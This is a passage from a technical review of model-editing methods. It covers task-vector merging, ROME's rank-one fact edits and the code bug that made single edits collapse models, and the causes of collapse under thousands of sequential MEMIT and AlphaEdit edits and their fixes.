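| None | 70.3 | 20.1 | 84.1 | 29.5 |
| Derivatives at θ₀ | 83.7 | 48.7 | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| Fixed curvature matrix | 77.0 | 34.2 | 88.6 | 72.8 |
| Actual output change | 82.2 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 89.8 |

With a tuned α, the derivatives at θ₀ were a good enough guide even though the model was not linear. In these runs, ordinary fine-tuning with that penalty even beat linearised fine-tuning with it, by 83.7 to 81.4 per cent on ViT-B/32. At α = 1 the same penalty lost 35 points on ViT-B/32, while penalising the actual output change lost about 6. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sum of the task vectors leaving the region where the linear approximation is accurate. That seems likely, although the output penalty also sees only one task vector at a time, so its success on the sum is an empirical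 finding and not a guarantee. (The fixed curvature penalty here is a simplified version of Porrello and colleagues' method, with a different training recipe.)

The choice of stand-in data also matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced ImageNet with random noise, the output penalty gave 69.2 per cent with the best α, slightly less than with no penalty. Noise excites few of the weight directions that real pictures depend on, so the penalty protected the wrong ones. This poor estimate of the protected subspace hurt the method that makes no linear approximation the most.

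Simple geometry suggests why α = 1 becomes harder to use as the number of tasks grows. The sum of eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length is about 2.8 times as long as each of them, so the merged model lies further from θ₀ than any of the fine-tuned models. Each task's output can also be disturbed by the other seven vectors, even in a linear model. If each of the seven shifts the output by the same amount, the total shift is about 2.6 times that amount when the shifts are unrelated and seven times when they are all in the same direction. Reducing α shrinks both the distance from θ₀ and these shifts, but it also weakens every task's own contribution.

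Merging seems to work better in larger models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the normalised accuracy of ordinary merged models rose from 76.5 per cent on ViT-B/32 to 88.8 per cent on ViT-L/14, and that the region of low disentanglement error grew. They suggest that because larger models have more weights, each weight has to move less, so the model stays closer to its linear approximation. The near-total recovery with the derivative penalty on ViT-L/14 at α = 1 fits this explanation. Size alone isn't enough, though, since ViT-L/14 still fell to 29.5 per cent without a penalty.

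The evidence on size is also limited. Two of the three encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, differ in patch size but have almost the same number of weights, so the three encoders cover only two sizes of one family of image models. The language experiment covers a single size, T5-base. Linearising that model gained 1.2 points with the best α, compared with 5.3 on ViT-B/32. Either language models of that size are less prone to nonlinear interference, or the six language tasks are so similar that shared directions dominate.

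## Single factual edits that damage the whole model

In 2024, researchers found that altering one matrix to change a single fact could leave a language model unable to write a coherent sentence. This kind of edit is chosen to change the matrix's other outputs as little as possible, whereas a task vector changes weights throughout the model. There is more reason to expect a single-fact edit to leave unrelated behavior intact than there is for a task vector, because part of the argument is exact.

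### Writing a fact into one matrix

The edits came from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In this locate-then-edit method, the engineer finds where the model recalls facts and then changes the weights there.

To find the place, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens of the subject (the words or word fragments that the model reads), which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered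 8.7 of them. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, which process each token separately. (Attention, the other main part of a layer, moves information between tokens.)

The tracing finds a region more reliably than a single layer. When Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *KnowledgeDebugger*, it pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on how they phrased the prompt.

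A feed-forward network multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME changes only W. It treats W as a memory in which the key is W's input at the subject's last token and the value is W's output.

1. **Compute the key.** The engineer runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the inputs that reach W. The average, k\*, represents the subject in varied contexts.
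2. **Find the value.** The engineer replaces the network's output at the subject's last token with a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model completes the prompt with the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. The result is v\*, and no weights have changed yet.
3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** The new matrix is

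Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one W currently returns. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text, so C describes which directions keys usually occupy. The numerator is a column vector times a row vector and the denominator is a single number, so the update is a rank-one matrix.

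If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

p · (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Of all the changes that send k\* to v\*, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for the Wikipedia keys.

All of this is exactly linear because ROME does not change the earlier layers, but the later layers are nonlinear. ROME accounts for them for the edited fact, because the search for v\* runs through the whole network. For other texts, the formula limits the change at the matrix but not its effect on the later layers.

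Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured how much each layer contributes to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 0.13 to the original answer's score before editing and 4.55 to the new answer's score afterward. Attention in the following layers also contributed much more after the edit. In the newer LLaMA-3.2 3B, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but the contribution of attention jumped at layers 19 to 21. The size of the change at the edited layer is therefore a poor guide to the edit's effect on the output.

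### Collapse after one edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for edits that damage the whole model. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they used perplexity, the exponential of the model's average negative log-likelihood per token on ordinary text. A model with a perplexity of 40 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens each time. They first confirmed, on 23 edited versions of each of three models, that benchmark scores fall as perplexity rises. They then made tens of thousands of single edits, each starting from the original model, computed perplexity on 50 sentences and counted any value above 1,000 as collapse.

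ROME caused all three models to collapse on some edits from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for testing editors. It collapsed GPT-2 XL 77 times, GPT-J (six billion weights) 85 times and Llama2-7b 21 times, which is fewer than four in every thousand edits for each model. On a second dataset, zsRE, it caused no collapses in GPT-J.

The worst edit to Llama2-7b raised its perplexity from 37.25 to 7,751, while a randomly chosen stable edit left it unchanged. After the worst edit, accuracy fell from 78.5 to 50.9 per cent on a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50, and from 68.1 to 0.1 per cent on predicting the last word of a passage. Yang and colleagues compared the two edited matrices with the original and found far larger weight changes in the collapsed model.

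The usual test of locality can miss this kind of damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score even though it raised perplexity to 6,275. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity unchanged at 68. Locality tests check only a few unrelated facts per edit, and researchers usually report the average over many edits, which hides a handful of ruined models.

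In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every damaging edit was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". In Llama2-7b, the subjects of the damaging edits ended in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

### Two kinds of key in one formula

Two groups independently traced the collapse to the code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first searched the method's mathematics for a reason why some updates should be so large and found none. They then discovered that the published code did not implement the published formula. It used the averaged key, k\*, in some places and the key of the bare prompt without any preceding text, which we can call k₀, in others:

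Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk₀).

The two keys are usually similar, so the mistake usually does little harm. If they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero.

Suppose that the denominator is 0.01 where consistent use of k\* would give 1. If the gap v\* − Wk₀ is about the same size as v\* − Wk\*, the update is 100 times too large. The edit still works when tested on the bare prompt, which picks up only a hundredth of the update and so gets exactly v\*. But when other text precedes the subject, the output moves by 100 times the intended amount. The output for an unrelated key with p = 0.02 should move by 2 per cent of the gap, but it moves by twice the gap. Small overlaps that are normally harmless therefore disturb the model on almost any text.

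The measured denominators fit this account. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), a follow-up to their first study, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that the denominator's absolute value in the collapse cases averaged 0.04 in GPT-2 XL, 0.04 in GPT-J and 0.01 in Llama2-7b. For normal edits, the averages were 9.60, 12.78 and 2.63. The numerators differed much less, by a factor of about two in GPT-2 XL, and in Llama2-7b they were smaller for the collapse cases.

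This also explains why the subject had to come first in the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the keys of first tokens are anomalous. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, they form a tight cluster, lying on average 0.58 from their common centre, while the keys of later tokens lie on average 13.9 from theirs. If the subject is a single word at the start of the prompt, k₀ belongs to the tight cluster, but k\*, which is computed with preceding text, does not. Adding text before the problematic prompts made the anomaly disappear.

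The origin of the anomaly is less clear. Part of the cause seems to be that a first token in these models can attend only to itself, since first tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions, don't show the anomaly. Position also plays some part. Giving first tokens the position code of second tokens cut the average perplexity of collapsed GPT-2 XL models from about 19,900 to 1,400, but GPT-J hardly improved.

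Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid the problem because their software places a special token before every input, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. The collapses that the 21 subjects ending in a full stop caused in Llama2-7b remain unexplained. Those subjects caused no collapse in the four other models the team tried, including Llama3-8b, and consistent keys also prevented the collapse in Llama2-7b.

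The later layers produced gibberish because the update was too large. This is not a failure of linearity, since the linear formula does not imply that an update of that size is safe. An engineer can detect the problem before using the model by calculating the size of the update.

### The repair

The fix is to use one kind of key throughout. The table shows the results when Yang and colleagues used k\* for every key in the edits that had caused collapse. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.

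| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Highest perplexity, original code | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Highest perplexity, consistent keys | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| Successful edits, bare prompt | 5.2% | 30.6% | 18.7% |
| Successful edits, random text before the prompt | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |

The repair prevented the collapse, but most of the edits no longer worked. The same arithmetic explains why. The repaired update gives k\* the right value, but if the bare prompt's key has only a hundredth of the required overlap with k\*, the bare prompt receives only a hundredth of the change. Placing random text before the prompt restores the overlap. Even then, the edits had success rates of only 17 to 33 per cent on rephrasings.

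The repair does little harm to ordinary edits. In 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that using k\* consistently lowered the success rate from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent, but raised the score on rephrasings from 96.3 to 99.1 and the locality score from 75.8 to 80.6. In GPT-2 XL, the combined score stayed at about 89. Using k₀ everywhere in GPT-J gave a combined score of 91.4, compared with 92.2 for k\* and 89.3 for the original code, so consistency seems to matter more than the choice of key.

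### Newer models and current code

Single-edit collapse still occurs in 2026 when people run the original code on an old model. EasyEdit, a widely used library, offers both the original ROME and the corrected version. Benz and colleagues used the original to make three new edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity about fiftyfold, and the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name has more than one token, did no such damage, nor did one with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt. The corrected code brought all measurements for the China edit back to normal.

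Holmov and colleagues also used EasyEdit to test thousands of CounterFact edits one at a time. After a ROME edit, average perplexity rose from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2 3B and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5 7B. The worst edit they list for GPT-2 XL raised perplexity to over 21 million. The average must exclude this edit, which alone would have raised the average across their 4,700 edits into the thousands. These extremes resemble the results of the original code.

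The newer models therefore seem far less fragile, and the corrected code has fixed every collapse case these teams tried it on. But the largest tests of the corrected code used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b. A bad edit that occurs once in a thousand would be easy to miss unless someone repeats the screening on newer models.

A single edit can cause interference even when the model remains stable, and Holmov and colleagues give a reason to expect some. They used training to find one set of weights to delete from the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, deleting that same set, 10 per cent of the matrix's weights, made the model prefer the original answer again in 82 per cent of new edits. This suggests that ROME mostly suppresses the old fact by drawing attention to a strong new signal, so related facts need not change along with it.

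### Overlap between keys

The coefficient p remains even when the code is correct. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, show what it measures. If we rescale every key as u = C^(−1/2)k, so that the rescaled keys vary equally in all directions, then the effect of editing fact i on fact j is governed by

p = (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (uᵢ · uᵢ).

Editing one fact doesn't change the value the edited matrix returns for another if their rescaled keys are orthogonal. Otherwise, the other fact's value changes in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Linear algebra exactly predicts this interference from shared directions.

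ROME's rescaling protects frequent patterns but makes an edit affect rare ones more. Suppose keys have two coordinates, the first common in ordinary text and the second rare, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If the edited key is (1, 1), then without rescaling the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half of the edit. With rescaling, the common key (1, 0) receives 1 per cent and the rare key (0, 1) receives 99 per cent.

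Hu and colleagues measured p for all pairs among 128 facts in eleven models with up to 13 billion weights. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had exceptions, though larger models had fewer. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs had a p of 1.00. One paired the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and another paired Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. If an engineer edits Mayakovsky's native language to French at that layer, Bukovsky's changes too.

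Similar spelling probably explains such pairs better than Hu and colleagues' view that the facts are closely related. ROME takes the key from the subject's last token, and most of these names end alike. GPT-J runs attention alongside the feed-forward network instead of before it, so the first feed-forward network processes each token in isolation and produces the same key for any two subjects whose last tokens match. Editing methods normally change later layers, where the model has already combined the tokens of a name.

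In those layers, overlap depends more on meaning. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 (0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction). The similarity was about 0.5 for the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16. An edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed the model's answer about the iPhone 11. Facts about the same subject overlap almost completely, because the key mainly identifies the subject and not the relation. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports similarities close to 1 for such facts in GPT-J, where a second edit to the same subject often undid the first.

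Liu and colleagues conclude that the rescaling by C is unnecessary, since the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal without it. It can also do harm, because it magnifies small differences along rare directions. In the example above, suppose a rephrased question shifts the edited subject's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8). The edit then has 90 per cent of its full effect on the rephrased question without rescaling, but only 80 per cent with it. When the team replaced C with the identity matrix, the shift in the update's effect between phrasings fell from 26.1 to 17.4. Their full method, which also changes how the value is found, had a locality score of 71.9, compared with 72.8 for MEMIT, a multi-layer successor to ROME that keeps C. Hu and colleagues had not found that keys tended towards orthogonality without rescaling, but they compared keys in the last layer of two Llama models, whereas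 editors work in earlier layers.

Key overlap may also predict damage from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training on up to a million new facts about random identifiers, whose keys overlap little with those of real subjects, reduced the model's recall of old facts by at most 4 percentage points. Forgetting rose sharply when the new subjects had meaningful names. In the paper's simplified model of memory, the new answer determines how large the disturbance is, and key overlap determines which old facts it affects.

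## Thousands of edits confined to an approximate null space

Engineers want to apply thousands of edits to the same weights of a deployed model, usually as corrections come in. Overlap between keys may hardly matter for one edit, but it can add up over thousands. In 2024, AlphaEdit seemed to solve this problem by confining every edit to directions that the stored keys do not use, with a proof that the old outputs could not change. Models still collapse after a few thousand AlphaEdit edits, and three papers from 2026 each explain the collapse differently.

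### Solving for many facts at once

AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extends ROME from one fact to many. Put the keys of the new facts in the columns of a matrix K₁ and the wanted values in the columns of V₁. K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, and V₀ = WK₀ holds the values that the matrix W returns for them. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

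‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the change to the old values, and since WK₀ = V₀, it equals λ‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

R is the residual, the difference between the values the engineer wants and the ones W returns now. The number λ sets the weight given to the old values. For GPT-J, λ was 15,000, and the statistics for the keys came from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

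ROME makes each edit produce exactly the wanted value. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that doing this for thousands of facts would probably cause conflicts or damage the model, so MEMIT fits the wanted values only approximately. It also spreads the change over several layers. It finds the wanted value at the last of these layers, L, and at each layer l tries to close a fraction 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining gap between the current value and the wanted one. In GPT-J, where MEMIT edits six layers, it tries to close a sixth of the gap at the first layer and all that remains at the last.

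MEMIT is a batch method that computes all the target values on the original model before it changes any weights. In GPT-J, it then wrote 10,000 facts in under an hour. If corrections arrive over time, engineers have to apply it repeatedly to a model it has already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact edits. The score on neighbouring facts declined continuously, although the gradual phase of forgetting lasted much longer than with ROME.

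### The guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the compromise between new and old facts. They compute K₀K₀ᵀ from the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero and put these in the columns of a matrix U. The projection P = UUᵀ satisfies PK₀ = 0, so for any update Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

This is exact however large Δ is. If each of 10,000 updates maps the stored keys to zero, so does their sum. An exact projection would also work for edits at several layers, because if one layer returns the same outputs as before for every word of a text, the text produces the same keys at the next layer.

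With the old facts safe, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The second term keeps the update small. In the third, K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the projection does not cover. Researchers call an editor history-aware if it protects earlier edits in this way. The constraint is stricter than one that protects only directions of high curvature, since a layer's output can change without changing the loss.

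The projection can require large updates. Suppose keys have two coordinates and every stored key is (1, 0). If the new subject's key is (1, 0.1), the edit can work only through the second coordinate, so the edit's entries must be ten times as large as the intended change in the output. The output for a key very close to the stored ones, such as (1, 0.01), then shifts by a tenth of that intended change.

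After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. For GPT-J the gap was small, 99.8 against 98.6 per cent. But on prompts about related subjects, the share of cases in which Llama3-8B preferred the correct answer fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9 per cent afterwards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the related subjects need not be among the 100,000 sampled facts, but it is a lot of interference for a method designed to prevent it.

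Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the scores for editing success and locality, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. In models that were initially capable, large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the refusal of unsafe requests. Researchers who apply one edit at a time see Llama3-8B fail earlier, after 2,000 to 4,000 edits. Batching may explain the difference, since the reproduction applied edits in batches of 100, so 5,000 edits changed the weights only 50 times.

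### Leakage from a null space that is not there

The first explanation is that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, as *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out. Llama3-8B's keys have 14,336 coordinates, and 100,000 keys normally span that space, so every eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is positive. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, and any nonzero update changes the value of at least one stored key.

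AlphaEdit gets round this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. (Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, while *BetaEdit* puts it at 0.02.) If the cut-off is ε, the exact guarantee weakens to

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ ε‖ΔP‖².

A small update therefore changes the old values only slightly. But the original theorem held for updates of any size, while under this inequality the change can grow in proportion to the update.

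Liu, Liu and Li made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B and measured the leak throughout as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where Δ is the sum of all edits so far. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero from early on and kept growing, and it often exceeded MEMIT's. This can happen because MEMIT still has a term that penalises changes to the old values, whereas AlphaEdit dropped that term, relying on the null-space guarantee.

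The danger from such a leak depends on how the leaks from separate edits combine. Suppose each edit changes the old values by 0.001 of their original size. If all the leaks point the same way, the total after 10,000 edits is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so the error is ten times as large as the values themselves. If their directions are random, the total is about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, which a model might well tolerate. After 2,000 edits the figures are 2 and 0.045. In both cases the errors add linearly, and they arise because the protected subspace is slightly wrong.

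The repair, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on ‖ΔPK₀‖² to the objective and rebuilds the projection every 1,000 edits so that it avoids the keys of earlier edits as well as the original ones. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the model's top prediction after the edits were applied one at a time. All three methods are history-aware here.

| | Llama3-8B, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
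|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

With an added term to protect earlier edits, MEMIT, which has no projection, held up through more edits than AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B but fewer on GPT-J. Null-space projection therefore does not reliably give better protection, and part of AlphaEdit's original lead over MEMIT probably came from its own term for earlier edits.

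BetaEdit combines a penalty on leakage into old facts with a rebuilt projection. On Llama3-8B, removing either one reduced success to zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits, so controlling leakage was necessary but not enough on that model. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered success by less than a point.

### Why protecting earlier edits protects everything else

The term for earlier edits also preserves the model's general knowledge, which is surprising because it covers only the edited facts. Liu, Liu and Li attribute this to a smaller total change in the weights. When two keys overlap, an editor without history changes the weights twice along the direction they share. A history-aware editor has to avoid the part of the new key that earlier edits already used, so its updates reinforce each other less. They prove that the sum of the history-aware updates is smaller, assuming that no two updates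 point against each other.

That assumption rules out the cancellation that kept the total at 0.1 or lower in the random case, so the theorem covers only the less favourable situations, but the experiments support its conclusion. The team also tried doubling λ, which shrinks every update, and protecting randomly chosen keys instead of the earlier edits' keys. Both slowed the growth of the total change somewhat but made edits less successful. Both the size of the updates and the directions they avoid seem to matter.

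### Values that grow with the weights

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, look at the size of the weights. They start from the simplest form of ROME's update, without the matrix C. It replaces the value that W returns for a key k, v_old, by v_new, and leaves W's action on all directions orthogonal to k alone. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of the matrix then changes by exactly

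‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix grows if the new value is longer than the old one and shrinks if it is shorter. (The same formula holds with C, after rescaling the keys and the weights.)

The rest of the argument rests on measurement. During sequential editing the length of the keys hardly varied. The squared lengths of both values rose roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖², and the slope for new values, s_new, was larger than the slope for old ones, s_old. Substituting these lines into the formula gives

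‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + constant, with R = 1 + (s_new − s_old)/‖k‖² > 1.

Here R is a scalar, the factor by which the squared norm grows with each edit. Larger weights lead to larger target values, which make the weights larger still. Even a factor of 1.001 multiplies the squared norm by 2.7 over 1,000 edits and by about 22,000 over 10,000. Liu, Zhu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of ‖Wₙ‖/‖W₀‖ against the number of MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B and GPT-J, and straight lines fitted both curves closely, as expected for exponential growth.

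They observe that target values scale with the weights but do not derive this. A likely reason is that later layers normalise the vectors they receive. If an edited layer has already made these vectors longer, a change of fixed size has less effect after normalisation, so the search for v_new has to make a larger change. MEMIT caps the change, but for GPT-J the cap is three quarters of the length of the current hidden state, so it rises as the hidden states grow. The feedback therefore runs through the nonlinear part of the network, even though each write to the matrix is linear.

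One line of code fixes this by rescaling v_new before each edit to a fixed length τ, the typical length of target values on the unedited model, while keeping its direction. The slope s_new then becomes zero, the factor R falls below 1, and the norm stays bounded.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues added this rescaling to four editors and tested them on Llama3-8B with CounterFact. They defined collapse as the first checkpoint at which a combined score for editing success, rephrasings and related facts fell to 60 or below. At the point where each editor collapsed without rescaling, the average of the three scores was 51.9 per cent, and with rescaling it was 89.3. This comparison favours the method because it is made where the original editors had failed. The scores are based on which of two answers the model prefers, so a ruined model gets about 50 per cent, and 51.9 means that almost none of the measured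 ability was left.

The number of edits before collapse is more informative. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with rescaling it had not collapsed by the end of the dataset, at 20,877 edits. Rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse only from 400 edits to 1,500. Keeping the norm down was therefore enough to prevent collapse within the dataset for AlphaEdit, which also protected earlier edits, but only delayed it for MEMIT, which did not protect them.

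The exact length matters little. Estimating τ from unusually short or long target values changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than a point. Single edits to a fresh model succeeded about as often with rescaling as without it, so rescaling does not work by weakening the edits.

The AlphaEdit result also suggests that leaks from updates of normal size are tolerable, closer to the 0.1 in the worked example than to the 10. The rescaled version uses the same approximate null space and adds no penalty on the leak, yet after 20,877 edits Llama3-8B still preferred the new answer in 98.0 per cent of cases, and most of its scores on general language tasks remained stable. This fits the inequality above, in which the leak is harmful mainly when the updates become large.

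### A recursion that departs from the batch solution

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the *BetaEdit* team and three colleagues, compared batch and sequential editing on Llama3-8B. Sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, but batch editing still worked after 10,000. So a change to the same matrices can store 10,000 facts and leave the model intact. Linear least squares finds this change when given all the facts together, but the usual sequential rules do not.

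The correct sequential rule takes a few lines to derive. Write r_i = v_i − W₀k_i for the residual of fact i, measured on the original weights W₀. After j edits the batch solution is Δ_j = B_jA_j⁻¹, where A_j adds up λK₀K₀ᵀ and the products k_ik_iᵀ, and B_j adds up the products r_ik_iᵀ. With one more fact, whose key is k and whose residual is r, we get

Δ_{j+1}A_{j+1} = Δ_jA_j + rkᵀ = Δ_j(A_{j+1} − kkᵀ) + rkᵀ,

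and therefore

Δ_{j+1} = Δ_j + (r − Δ_jk)kᵀA_{j+1}⁻¹.

According to the paper, history-aware editors use the same formula but omit Δ_jk, the effect that earlier edits already have on the new key. Plain MEMIT also leaves the earlier keys out of A.

A matrix with a single entry shows the effect of these omissions. Let every key equal 1, let the stored knowledge contribute 1 to A, and let every edit have the same residual r. Without history, each edit adds r/2, so 10,000 edits move the weight by 5,000r. A history-aware editor adds r/2, then r/3, then r/4 and so on, for a total of about 8.8r. The batch solution moves the weight by 10,000r/10,001, or just under r. All the edits have the same target value, so a total change of r would satisfy them all. The other two rules overshoot because they add a further change for each edit.

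Liu, Liu and colleagues prove corresponding upper limits for real matrices. Let C_k and C_r be the greatest lengths of any key and any residual, and let α > 0 be a lower limit on how strongly the keys cover every direction. Over t edits, the weights' norm can grow by at most

- C_r t/(2√λ_min) without history, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ,
- (C_rC_k/α)(1 + log t) with history,
- C_rC_k/α with the batch-equivalent rule.

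The condition α > 0 requires keys in every direction. That is the same property that deprives AlphaEdit of a true null space.

The rules differ in where their target values come from. If an engineer computes v on the original model but measures the residual on the current weights, the residual is v − W₀k − Δ_jk. This already contains the supposedly missing term, so the ordinary history-aware rule becomes the batch rule. In practice, editors find v by adding an optimised change to what the edited model currently returns, so earlier drift becomes part of the next target. The batch-equivalent method instead takes its keys and residuals from the original weights. This also breaks the norm feedback, because the targets no longer depend on the size of the edited weights.

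The new rule kept Qwen3-8B working through 10,000 single edits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, editing success fell from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 72.5 to 70.5, and the norms of the five edited matrices rose by 4 to 25 per cent. On Llama3-8B, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit reached 92.5 per cent success after 10,000 edits, compared with 73.2 for BetaEdit. This version uses AlphaEdit's approximate null space with no penalty for leakage, so its result also suggests that leakage was not the main cause of the collapse.

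### Linear, logarithmic or exponential growth

The norm-feedback paper predicts exponential growth, while *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives linear or logarithmic growth for much the same editors. The predictions differ because the papers make different assumptions about the values. If every new value has a fixed length, as it does after rescaling, the weights stay bounded. If every edit adds a change of fixed size to the current value, the weights can grow linearly, or logarithmically when the editor is history-aware. If the change is proportional to the current weights, they grow exponentially when the editor is not history-aware.

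Exponential growth matches the straight lines on the logarithmic plots for plain MEMIT and explains why rescaling the values helps so much. But the derivation has no term for earlier edits, so it doesn't explain why history-aware editors last for thousands of edits and plain ones for hundreds. The bounds for fixed residuals correctly predict that history-aware editors last longer.

The logarithmic bounds do not explain the collapse. In one run of history-aware MEMIT, the weight norm rose dramatically around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and language ability fell sharply, whereas logarithmic growth keeps slowing. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits C_k and C_r can themselves rise with the weights, so the bounds stop constraining anything near the collapse. A reasonable reading is that fixed residuals describe the long stable period and feedback describes how it ends.

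Suppose that the residual in the one-entry matrix is always a tenth of the current weight. If earlier edits are not protected, each new edit enlarges the weight by 5 per cent, and 1,000 edits multiply it by more than 10²¹. If they are protected, the t-th edit multiplies the weight by only 1 + 0.1/(t + 1), and 1,000 edits multiply it by 1.9. Protecting earlier edits can therefore restrain the feedback for a long time without removing it.

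The norm swings strongly from one edit to the next, with the largest swings in GPT-J, and neither account predicts this. The exact recursion at least allows it, since a new value shorter than the old one makes the matrix smaller.

### How far better linear algebra goes

The batch-equivalent rule solves the same least-squares problem as MEMIT, but does so correctly. This was enough to prevent collapse over 10,000 edits in models with up to eight billion weights, even though the rule does not model the later layers or measure curvature. In this case, then, sequential editing failed mostly for reasons other than the limits of linear reasoning. Engineers applied a linear formula to the wrong residuals, and the nonlinear search for target values amplified the error.

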